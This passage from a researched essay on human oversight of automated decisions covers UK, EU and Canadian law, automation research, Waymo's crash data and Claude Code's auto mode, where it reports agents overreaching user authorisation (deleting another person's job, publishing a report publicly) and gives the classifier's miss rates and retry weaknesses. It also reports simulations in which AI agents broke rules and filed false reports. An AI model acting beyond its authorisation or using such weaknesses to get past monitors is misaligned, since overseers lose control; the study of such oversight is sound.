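Britain has instead loosened its limits on automated decisions. Its *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now let software alone make most significant decisions, provided they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The privacy lawyer Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive framework.

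The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Ministers can specify, with Parliament's approval, which cases meet that test. A weaker test applies to Britain's intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, so a human veto would be enough to keep a decision out of that category even if nobody ever used it.

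For everyone else, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets a stricter standard. This draft guidance requires a person to be involved before the organisation applies the decision, while she can still change it, and in every case. Checking a few cases now and then is not enough, and neither is having designed the system. Applied to the bank's five settings, the draft gives roughly these results:

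| Setting | Does the analyst's role count as meaningful involvement? |
|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The question doesn't arise, because the output has no effect on the customer |
| Advice | Yes, if she weighs the case herself |
| Prior approval | Yes, if she properly reviews every hold and can refuse it |
| Supervision | No, because the hold takes effect before she reviews it |
| Acting alone, with a later audit | No, because the audit comes too late and misses most cases |

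Supervision therefore counts as automation in the ICO's sense, even if an analyst watches the screen all day. The bank may still use it, but must give the customer the new safeguards if a hold significantly affects her. The ICO says that freezing an account over suspected fraud, for example, can be a significant decision.

### Rules that depend on the stakes

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring or recruitment, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

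The Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision. It comes closest with remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a watch list. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. The Act also excludes fraud detection from its high-risk category for credit scoring, so Article 14 may not apply to the bank's fraud detector, although it would apply to a loan-scoring system.

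In June 2026 the Council of the EU approved amendments to the Act that give organisations more time to prepare, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. The duties for listed uses such as credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028.

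Canada comes closer to a permanent human role. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which covers federal departments, sorts systems into four levels by their likely impact on people's rights, health and economic interests, and on the environment. Software may decide without direct human involvement at the lower two levels, where the effects tend to be brief and reversible. A human must make the final decision at the upper two, where the effects are hard or impossible to reverse. To lift that requirement, a department would have to show that the system's impact was smaller, since a good track record isn't enough.

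### What makes a review meaningful

A human signature alone proves little. The ICO's draft and the EDPS's paper largely agree on what a reviewer needs, though the EDPS's paper offers practical advice and doesn't interpret the law.

The human reviewer needs authority to change the outcome, in practice as well as on paper. The EDPS describes a Polish system, in use from 2014 to 2019, that sorted unemployed people into three groups to decide how much help they got. Employment advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Years earlier, the ICO had said that reviewers must be confident nobody will penalise them for overriding a system, as quoted in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The ICO also warned that decisions may count as solely automated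 if reviewers routinely agree with the software and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output.

The ICO expects reviewers to have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks. The EDPS adds that they may need professional knowledge, for example to judge a medical scan, and recommends showing them cases where the system failed.

She also needs the facts behind the decision, not only the score. If the customer wants to contest it, she needs an explanation as well. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. According to Rijo, a company that calls its method a trade secret has to put that claim to a regulator or a court rather than refuse to explain.

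Finally, the reviewer needs time, and how much depends on the question. In an example from the EDPS, a reviewer can confirm almost at once that a photograph shows a person driving, but needs longer to judge whether that person is breaking the law.

The EDPS also makes it a condition that the reviewer wants to protect the people affected, which the ICO's list leaves out. An analyst might have authority, training, information and time, but if the bank pays her by the number of cases she closes, she has a reason not to use them. Organisations also seem to struggle with the basic requirements. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that they apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

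### When a reviewer adds only delay

The most serious objection to a permanent human role is that it may slow decisions down without improving them. The EDPS itself quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and her colleagues, who warn that combining humans and software can produce "the worst of both worlds", where slow humans delay the software and their biases make its decisions less consistent.

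Suppose the bank's detector flags 4,000 payments a day, and ten analysts each spend seven hours reviewing them. They have 63 seconds per payment, enough to read the score and the payee's name but not to phone the customer. Honest customers wait longer, and the analysts approve almost everything. If the software needs an analyst's agreement to hold a payment, some of the money will also reach thieves while cases wait in the queue.

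Human review may be useful even when reviewers almost always agree with the system. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. They may have deferred to the software, or it may usually have been right. To find out which, the police would need to know what happened in the cases where the system was wrong.

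Supporters can reply that the objection is to token review, which regulators already decline to count as human involvement. The EDPS recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's suggestions, an organisation should treat the system as if it were acting on its own and oversee it effectively. The remedy is to review fewer decisions more thoroughly. If a proper review, including a call to the customer, takes 15 minutes, the same ten analysts can manage 280 a day. The bank could reserve these reviews for account suspensions and other serious measures, and let software place short holds on the remaining payments. A short hold can still do serious harm, as the ICO's example of a frozen account suggests, so customers would need a quick way to reach a person.

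This reply makes the position more credible but more expensive to apply. A bank with more than 280 serious cases a day would have to hire more analysts or suspend fewer accounts. Auditing a sample would cost less, but the EDPS points out that errors outside the sample can go unnoticed. Some systems should not be used at all, even with human review. The EDPS, for example, would reject emotion recognition in recruitment outright rather than rely on a recruiter to correct its results.

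The reply also depends on analysts catching errors in 15 minutes that they would miss in one. If they don't, the argument from irreversible harm is much weaker, because the extra check prevents little harm. The right to be heard depends less on how many errors analysts catch, because the customer with the funeral bill could still explain it to someone able to release her money.

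## The case for ending case-by-case human approval

Some critics doubt that more time and better training would make case-by-case approval work. One group argues that the middle of the autonomy scale, where software does the work while a person watches, is the most dangerous arrangement, and that organisations should avoid it or move past it quickly. Another group would take people off individual cases and have them choose the systems, set limits on what the systems can do and audit the results. Both groups think a person's agreement to each decision is the wrong safeguard to rely on, though neither wants software to run without oversight.

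### Bainbridge's ironies

The worry about the middle of the scale comes from industrial plants. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that designers often automate a process because they think its operators are unreliable, then leave the operators with whatever the designers couldn't automate. The operators then have to watch the software and take over when it fails, and automation makes them worse at both.

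Bainbridge cites vigilance research from 1950, which found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Taking over from an automated system is hard because skills fade without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct herself. An expert who has only watched for years may perform like a novice, and she has to take over when something has gone wrong and the work requires more skill than usual. She also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get that feel, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have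 that time.

The operator also struggles to judge whether the software is right. If a company installed it because it decides faster and better than she does, she can't check its decisions as it makes them. She can only ask whether the results look acceptable, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". The bank's analyst has a similar problem with a fraud score that draws on more facts than she can read. She can trust the score or investigate the case from the beginning, and if she always investigates, the score saves her no work. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operator still made the decisions and checking the computer added to the workload.

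Bainbridge still expected people to be heavily involved in control, partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them. She suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short part of each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If nobody could provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. She also warned that the most successful systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get so little practice.

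Her argument applies more strongly to supervision than to prior approval. When the bank's analyst supervises the system, she is in a similar position to the plant operator, because the system keeps acting while she tries to understand what it has done. If she instead approves each hold in advance, she never has to take control of a process that is already going wrong, but her attention and skills can still fade, and she may then approve holds she should refuse.

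### Why Waymo skipped the supervised stage

Google's self-driving car project, now the company Waymo, found that some drivers stopped paying attention while the car drove itself on the motorway. In the autumn of 2012 it lent cars to Google employees who did not work on the software. According to Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), the volunteers merged onto the motorway themselves, settled into a lane and switched on the self-driving feature. They had promised in writing to pay attention the whole time and knew a camera was recording them, but one still turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop. Drivers in a filmed Google test also used their phones and put on make-up, and one took a nap, according to CarAdvice's *Napping driver leads Google to end level-three Autonomous development*.

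Although Bainbridge had expected operators to stop watching after a long period of good performance, Google's volunteers stopped within weeks. The engineers considered ways to keep drivers alert, but research on handovers was discouraging. In one study, drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely. In another, some took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert, long enough to travel more than a quarter of a mile at motorway speed. Even then, a driver might not understand the traffic well enough to know what to do.

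The company decided to build cars that need no human intervention, both for safety and to serve people who can't drive.

Its cars now have a long record. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. The company compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same places:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
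|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The human figures come from police records of passenger-car crashes on similar kinds of road. Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the injury figure to account for unreported crashes. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists.

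The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, did its own analysis of four cities. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. Injury crashes were 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). The results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and slightly more in Austin, where the sample was small.

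These results are strong evidence that a company can make self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers without first selling a supervised version. They are weaker evidence that supervision is the most dangerous stage, because neither analysis includes cars that drive themselves while a person watches. Waymo supports that claim with reaction times and some alarming video, but no crash rates.

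A company that accepts the claim can still expand in stages. It can keep the system away from customers until it works without help, start in a small area, and then widen the area instead of gradually withdrawing human supervision. The bank could run its fraud detector in shadow mode, then let it act alone on small payments between existing customers, and later on larger ones. An analyst would never have to supervise its live decisions. But the bank would need good evidence from shadow mode, because no human would catch the system's first real mistake before it affected a customer.

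### Green's institutional oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, objects to laws that let governments use an algorithm as long as a human oversees each result. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular result, as when a judge decides whether to follow a risk score and release a defendant before trial.

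Policies that require human oversight assume that people can oversee algorithms well, but Green argues that most of the research suggests they can't do so reliably. He writes that policymakers often appeal to human rights and dignity but rarely cite evidence that oversight protects either. When they cite research on how people use algorithms, they usually do so to express reservations, especially about automation bias.

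He thinks ineffective oversight can do harm, because it makes a bad tool look acceptable. An agency can adopt an inaccurate or unfair algorithm, say that a human makes the final decision, and face fewer questions about the algorithm. If something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the employee who approved the result. His examples of policies that use human involvement as a safeguard include Article 22 of the GDPR and Canada's directive.

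Suppose a welfare agency buys a tool that flags 1,000 claims as fraudulent, and 300 of the flags are wrong. The agency promises that a caseworker will approve every stopped payment. If caseworkers notice one wrong flag in five, 240 people still lose money they were owed. The promise may also have helped the agency win approval for a tool that nobody would have accepted based on its accuracy alone.

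Green would replace this promise with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing. The agency could not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, is poorly suited to the decision or is untrustworthy, even with a human in charge. If the agency wanted human oversight as a safeguard, it would have to show that the oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It would then publish the justification for public review, and could not start using the algorithm without the public's approval.

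The promotion rule that Weber and Taneja proposed counts how often people correct the system. Green instead wants to know whether the person and the algorithm together decide better than the person alone. The welfare agency could test this before putting any claimants at risk by giving caseworkers old claims whose true outcomes it knows, some with the tool's flags and some without, and comparing their mistakes on the two sets.

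Green opposes both abandoning human oversight of government algorithms and banning the algorithms completely. He would still let a caseworker approve each decision where the agency has evidence that this helps, so the burden of proof falls on the agency.

Public review also has weaknesses. Citizens may lack the time or expertise to assess a technical report, and an agency can present its evidence selectively. Approval comes before most of the problems appear, so the agency would have to repeat the review whenever the tool or its caseload changed. The customer with the funeral bill would also still need a way to appeal, which a review of the whole system can't replace.

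The public step is also hard to apply to private companies. A bank could produce Green's written justification for its fraud detector, but it has no electorate to approve it. A regulator could do so instead, but this would slow the changes that banks make to keep up with fraudsters.

### How auto mode sorts actions

Claude Code's auto mode is a working example of how a product can replace most case-by-case approval. Users were accepting 93% of requests for permission, as Anthropic reported in early 2026. Auto mode treats actions differently according to what they could damage:

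- A fixed list lets through actions that can't change anything, such as reading files and searching text. Users can add narrow rules of their own, for example to allow a tool that tidies the layout of code. Auto mode suspends most rules broad enough to permit almost any command.
- The agent can create and edit files inside the project folder without a further check, because developers can review those changes later in their version-control system.
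- All other actions go to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block them. These include shell commands, visits to web pages, the use of outside tools, and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

The classifier checks both what an action would do and whether the user authorised it. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked the agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computer cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode would block this, because the job might have belonged to someone else. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something it shouldn't.

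Anthropic split the classifier's work into a fast check and a slower one. In the fast check, the model gives only a yes or no, and it is instructed to block if in doubt. Most actions pass and go ahead at once. If the fast check flags an action, the same model reasons through the case before deciding. This saves time and computing power, because the model reasons only about the few flagged actions.

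The fast check has to be the cautious one because the slower check receives only the actions that the fast check flags. The slower check can release those actions, but it can't catch any that the fast check missed.

Anthropic tested both checks on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions. The fast check alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, which would make the agent tiresome to use. Adding the slower check, which reviews the actions the fast one flags, cut the figure to 0.4%.

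The slower check also releases some actions it should have stopped. Anthropic tested both checks on 52 real cases in which the agent had tried to do more than its user had authorised. The fast check alone missed 6.6% of them, and the two together missed 17%, or about nine cases. With a sample this small, the true miss rate for the two together could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The test also included only cases where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. It therefore left out any overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

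In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefit outweighed the other errors it caused.

Whether a 17% miss rate is an improvement depends on how closely a user reviewed actions before. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off permission requests, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who had carefully checked every action. It calls auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

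### How auto mode became the default

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had already chosen another setting. Enterprise customers, and those using Claude through its API or a cloud provider, still had to switch it on, which gave their administrators time to review the change. On 22 October Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps the following week for the same three plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their default.

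Anthropic justified the change partly with an experiment in which the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than paid human testers did. It also used an AI model to grade real sessions from May and June 2026, which its safety systems had flagged for review, for harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Among those flagged sessions, the model found unrequested harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a live company database in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

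That comparison favours auto mode but doesn't prove that the mode caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, so people with riskier work may have kept manual approval. The figures also cover only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data, so they don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

Users approve 97% of Claude's requests to carry out a single action but reject 39% of the whole plans it presents. Some of those rejections must reflect a preference for another design, and most single actions are probably harmless. Even so, people seem to engage more with a plan than with a stream of separate commands, which supports moving their effort to an earlier, more general decision.

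Anthropic did half of what Green says an agency should do. It published a written justification with evidence about both the software and the human approval that the software replaced. But Anthropic judged that evidence itself, and the new setting applied to users unless they or an administrator had chosen otherwise.

In August it still recommended that users personally review important changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs on. The classifier is never supposed to approve certain actions, such as sending secret data outside the company. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

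### Who oversees the checker?

An automated checker can fail too, and someone has to notice when it does, a problem Bainbridge raised in 1983. People can't watch for rare faults, so a plant needs automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms stop working. She suggested that some situations need "alarms on alarms", but someone would still have to notice when the second set failed.

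One answer is that someone who oversees the checker can do a different job from someone who reviews cases. She can measure error rates, study failures and rewrite the rules without having to judge each action before it happens or keep a queue of people waiting. Bainbridge herself concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure.

This answer works better for common errors than for rare ones. Suppose one agent action in 10,000 is dangerous and the classifier misses 17% of those. In a million actions, 17 dangerous ones get through. An auditor who reads 1,000 permitted actions at random has less than a 2% chance of seeing one, and she would have to read about 59,000 to expect to find one. But users would notice when the classifier wrongly blocked ordinary actions, because that would interrupt their work. Their complaints would push the company to make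 the classifier more lenient, even if it was already missing too many dangerous actions.

Auditors can avoid this problem by testing the checker on actions they know to be dangerous. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode's classifier this way. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again on cases Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the cases the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Such a test provides much better evidence than a random sample of the same size, although it covers only the dangers the testers thought of.

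An automated checker may also share the weaknesses of the system it checks. Anthropic built the classifier on one of its own models. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had read too much into a user's request, the same mistake that leads the agent to overreach. Colleagues can also share a misunderstanding, but copies of one model will tend to repeat it in every session.

Waymo's experience shows why the overseer should sometimes be an outsider. In December 2025 the company recalled its software because its cars could slow or stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm and then pass it. It said it had finished updating all the affected cars that November. A year later the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents had happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895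 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The regulator has not yet decided whether the fix was adequate. A car can pass a stopped school bus many times without hitting anyone, so an excellent crash record would not reveal the fault.

The outsiders also need data and enough staff to use it. American regulators require operators of driverless cars to report their crashes, and both Waymo and the insurers' institute used these reports to make their comparisons. But the institute's researchers had to classify written crash descriptions, and in *Rise of the machines* they call this method unsustainable as the number of driverless cars grows. Auditing whole systems takes far less work than approving every case, but the work still increases with the number of systems and incidents and has to be funded.

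## Should a component choose its own enforcement method?

People who no longer review individual cases can still decide in advance what a system does when it finds a breach. They can tie each kind of breach to one response, let a component choose from a short list, or let it learn which penalties bring the results they want. This decision matters even when the detector is right, because a bank that correctly suspects a payment can still do too much or too little about it.

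### Preventing a breach or responding to it

Researchers who study multi-agent systems, in which many programs with different goals share one environment, distinguish two ways to implement a rule. Regimentation makes the rule impossible to break, while enforcement leaves violations possible but attaches consequences to them. A city that wants fewer cars on a road can close the road or fine drivers who use it. A bank can make its app refuse a blacklisted payee, or the bank can let the customer start the payment and then put it on hold.

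Prevention avoids the harm a breach would do, but it doesn't suit every rule. Derakhshan, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2013) point out in *Dynamic assignment of roles, rights and responsibilities in normative multi-agent systems* that rules can conflict, and a designer may be unable to say in advance which should give way. British drivers must keep left, for example, but if a landslip blocks the lane, it would be absurd to wait for someone to clear it when they could drive carefully round it on the right. Prevention also suits prohibitions better than duties, because a designer can disable a forbidden action but can't force an outside program to carry out a required one.

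Derakhshan and colleagues also separate penalties that deter from penalties that repair. A deterrent has to cancel out the offender's gain, and it works only if the authorities detect most breaches. A library fine makes up for the late return of a book, and if nobody else wants the book, the library may even end up better off. Many of the bank's responses neither deter nor repair. A hold on a payment, for example, prevents a loss that may be about to happen, and it often affects a customer who has broken no rule.

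Software can do part of the work of enforcement. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) describes five enforcement roles. A detector notices an action that a rule covers. An evaluator decides whether the action broke the rule and which sanction fits, and an executor applies the sanction. A controller checks whether past sanctions worked, and a legislator revises the rules.

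An evaluator with a fixed response table only looks up the response. If it instead has a bounded menu, which is a set of permitted responses with an upper limit on severity, it can choose among them. A component that also acts as controller and legislator can change the penalties themselves. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of collusion between AI-run firms in a model market, calls such changes meta-governance and distinguishes them from ordinary enforcement.

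### A fixed response table

Much of the case for a fixed table rests on what officials have done without one. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how Dutch officials used to award student grants. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. Officials also gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Software that applies the same criteria to every application cannot make such judgements.

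Dutch speeding fines went through the same change. Until 1990, a police officer could give a driver a warning or a ticket, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge might make the final decision. Since then, cameras have photographed number plates and a central agency's computers have sent out the fines. When Bovens and Zouridis were writing, exceeding the limit by 15 kilometres an hour brought the same fine whatever the circumstances. Drivers could know the fine in advance, and its authority came from a published rule rather than an officer's impression of the driver.

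Bovens and Zouridis cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when software fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the software covered only part of a decision and officials relied on it too heavily. That finding favours a complete table over one that leaves gaps for busy staff to fill.

A fixed response can also make a threat more believable. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) compare a penalty that officials cannot waive with an army burning the bridges behind it, which shows the enemy that it will not retreat. They reserve this approach for industries that have not responded to milder measures, because it makes regulation more rigid and hostile.

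The main objection is rigidity. Before 1990, a Dutch driver who could show that a road sign was missing might get the fine reduced. Under the new system, the law no longer allowed this. Bovens and Zouridis call this "digital rigidity". They suggest hardship clauses, which let people raise circumstances the software doesn't cover, and a guarantee that a staff member will assess a case on request.

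Designers can also write exceptions into the table. In an example from Yan and colleagues, a program that misses a three-second deadline is fined unless it is in an emergency. But designers can only include exceptions they have thought of. The bank's table has no entry for funerals, so the customer paying for her mother's funeral would still need a person to hear her case.

A fixed table does not get rid of discretion either. Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion moves from the official at the counter to the system's designers, who must decide what a vague term in the law means before they can program it. The designers of the Dutch student finance system chose one reading of the rules on travel expenses, and a court later rejected it. A mistake in the software affects everyone the system covers, not just one official's cases, as happened with Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically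 raised debts against welfare recipients. Bovens and Zouridis therefore want agencies to publish their decision trees and parliaments to review them.

People and programs can also exploit a response that they know will follow automatically. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested a table with one entry: if any agent reports another for breaking a rule, the system permanently removes the accused agent. They ran it in three simulations, in which AI agents marketed products on social media, competed as chatbot services, or fished in a shared lake. Half the agents in each simulation were bad actors. In one version, the researchers created the bad actors by training a model on bad advice and insecure code, neither of which had anything to do with reporting.

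The bad agents broke the rules and filed false reports against their competitors. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, the agents trained on bad advice and code mostly reported accurately, perhaps because a rival that overfished left less for them. A bank that froze an account after every report of fraud would also invite false reports, since a shopkeeper could use one to shut down a rival.

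Ye and Steinhardt got better results when the system tracked how reliable each agent had been over time and penalised repeated false reports more and more heavily. Their best version removed half as many good agents as the simple rule did, while removing the same share of bad agents. No version was best in every setting. The results come from 15-round simulations in which an AI model judged who had broken a rule, so the exact figures may not carry over to a real market. But the improvement didn't require letting a component choose its own enforcement method. People can write the rules for scores and penalties in advance, provided the response depends on an agent's history and not on a single report.

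### A bounded menu

A bounded menu lets the response fit the case while keeping the most severe measures out of the component's reach. The best-known argument for graduated responses concerns human regulators. Ayres and Braithwaite picture the regulator's options as a pyramid. In their example, the regulator starts with persuasion and moves up only if that fails:

1. Persuasion
2. A warning letter
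3. A civil fine
4. Criminal prosecution
5. A temporary shutdown or suspension of the firm's licence
6. Permanent loss of the licence

The regulator begins by cooperating, becomes stricter if the firm doesn't cooperate, and eases off when the firm complies again. Most cases should end at the lower steps of enforcement. The steps will differ from one industry to another.

A regulator whose only penalty is drastic often has no credible threat. If it can punish a television station only by taking it off the air, it will rarely do so, and the station knows that. Ayres and Braithwaite note a similar effect in criminal law, where many police officers decline to arrest drunk drivers if a conviction means certain imprisonment. A range of penalties also removes a reason for firms to stall. If a firm faces no extra penalty for resisting, it can save money by delaying compliance and bargaining for a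 better deal.

The evidence in the 1992 book is weaker than the argument. An earlier study of 96 Australian regulators found a group that hardly ever used its enormous powers, as the theory would predict, but the data could not show whether those regulators achieved more than others. In *Responsive regulation*, a later summary on his website, Braithwaite lists newer studies that he considers evidence that the approach is effective. He also calls flexible listening more fundamental than the pyramid.

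The bank's menu might contain a warning, a delay of up to four hours and referral to an analyst, with account suspensions reserved for staff. Online platforms similarly choose whether to label a post, hide it or remove it. The pyramid fits the bank's dealings with a merchant who keeps breaking its rules, because they deal with each other repeatedly and the merchant can change its behaviour. It fits a single suspicious payment less well. A thief who receives a warning will still take the money, so the first response may have to be strong enough to stop the loss. A component that escalates after three flagged payments but can't consider the customer's explanation leaves out the part that Braithwaite considers most important.

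### Whose costs count?

A component that chooses its own enforcement method needs a way to compare the options. Suppose a customer sends £500 and the detector estimates a 30% chance of fraud. The component may allow the payment, delay it, or freeze the account. If it allows a fraudulent payment, the £500 is lost. A freeze stops the fraud but costs an innocent customer £200 in missed bills and wasted time. A delay stops 80% of fraud and costs an innocent customer £10.

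| Response | Expected loss to fraud | Expected harm to an innocent customer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 30% × £500 = £150 | None | £150 |
| Freeze | None | 70% × £200 = £140 | £140 |
| Delay | 30% × 20% × £500 = £30 | 70% × £10 = £7 | £37 |

The delay is by far the best option. If only the other two had been available, the component would have frozen the account, at nearly four times the expected cost. This is a good reason to include mild responses among the options, whoever chooses between them.

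Now suppose the component values the customer's harm from a freeze at only £20, perhaps because the bank has counted only the cost of handling her complaint. The expected cost of freezing falls to 70% × £20 = £14, which makes freezing the cheaper option. The payment is no more suspicious than before, and an innocent customer still loses £200, but the calculation now omits most of her loss. The component would choose to freeze at any value below about £53.

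The same two figures change the bank's policy across all its payments:

| Value placed on the harm from a freeze | Allow if the chance of fraud is | Delay if it is | Freeze if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| £200 | Below 2.4% | 2.4% to 65.5% | Above 65.5% |
| £20 | Below 2.4% | 2.4% to 9.1% | Above 9.1% |

With the lower value, the bank would freeze accounts even when about nine in ten of the payments were honest. The component can also be too lenient. If customers bear the losses from fraud and the component counts only the bank's costs, it will assign no cost to allowing a payment and will allow every one.

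Choosing an enforcement method therefore means choosing whose costs count. Whoever enters £200 or £20 is setting the bank's policy, even if she thinks of the figure as a technical setting. She is the kind of system designer Bovens and Zouridis describe.

Once people have agreed on the costs, they can work out the thresholds and write them into a fixed table, so letting a component choose its own method adds nothing in ordinary cases. It helps to give the component that choice when it has information the table leaves out. For example, if a customer's rent is due tomorrow and a freeze would cost her £2,000, while a delay would still cost £10, freezing is cheaper only if the chance of fraud is above about 95%. It would be sensible for the component to supply facts about her situation and for accountable people to set the value of each kind of harm. The component would also have to record the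 figures it used so that someone could check them later.

### Auto mode's response ladder

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier decides only whether to block an action, and Anthropic has set in advance what happens next.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the job, not to work around the restriction. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user takes over approval. If Claude Code is running in a script with no user to ask, the software ends the process at that point. The system only attaches a warning, and still passes the content on, when a web page or file seems to contain instructions meant to hijack the agent or when a sub-agent returns work that the classifier flags as suspicious.

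In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next.

If the agent can try again, a wrongful block causes only a short detour. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the classifier would wrongly block about four ordinary actions in a task of 1,000. If every block ended the session, and the errors were independent, fewer than one in 50 such tasks would finish. A bank could not copy the retry approach directly, because a customer whose payment fails three times may have missed a deadline by then.

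Retries also give a dangerous action more than one chance to get through. If an agent makes three equally dangerous attempts, and the classifier's 17% miss rate applies independently to each, at least one will get through 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since the agent has instructions to choose something safer and the classifier may catch similar attempts for the same reason. Still, three attempts is a lot to allow before a person gets involved when a single success could do permanent damage.

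Organisations can add to the list of actions that the classifier should never approve, even if a user asks for them. Anthropic calls these rules "hard denies". They resemble regimentation but don't make a breach impossible, because the classifier still has to recognise it. In an earlier test on 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside, the classifier missed 5.7%. A computer with no outside connection would have stopped all of them. If an action must never happen, an organisation should remove the access it requires and use the classifier as a backup.

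Auto mode fits a wider change described in *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), which compares older multi-agent systems with those built on language models. Older systems often relied on monitoring agents that fined or excluded offenders, while newer ones rely more on guidance beforehand and on agents correcting themselves. But agents can ignore guidance, as the bad agents in Ye and Steinhardt's experiments did when they broke the rules in their instructions.

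### A component that revises its own penalties

The case for letting a component change penalties is that nobody may know in advance which penalty works. A fine that keeps traffic moving at noon may be pointless at midnight, and some rules do more harm than good when everyone obeys them. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2020) designed a component that learns which penalties work and which rules help while a system is running, and tested it on simulated traffic.

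Their cars drive round a two-lane ring road with a speed limit and a minimum distance between cars. Breaking either rule carries a fine from 0 to 3 units. The city has two goals: short journeys and few cars at a standstill. The component works in a loop:

1. It records the traffic conditions, whether drivers obeyed each rule and whether the city met its goals.
2. It uses these records to train a Bayesian network, a set of linked variables with a probability for each value of a variable, given the variables that influence it. Here, traffic conditions influence whether drivers obey, and both influence whether the city meets its goals.
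3. It estimates the chance of meeting the goals under the current fines. If the chance reaches a target set by the designers, the fines stay as they are.
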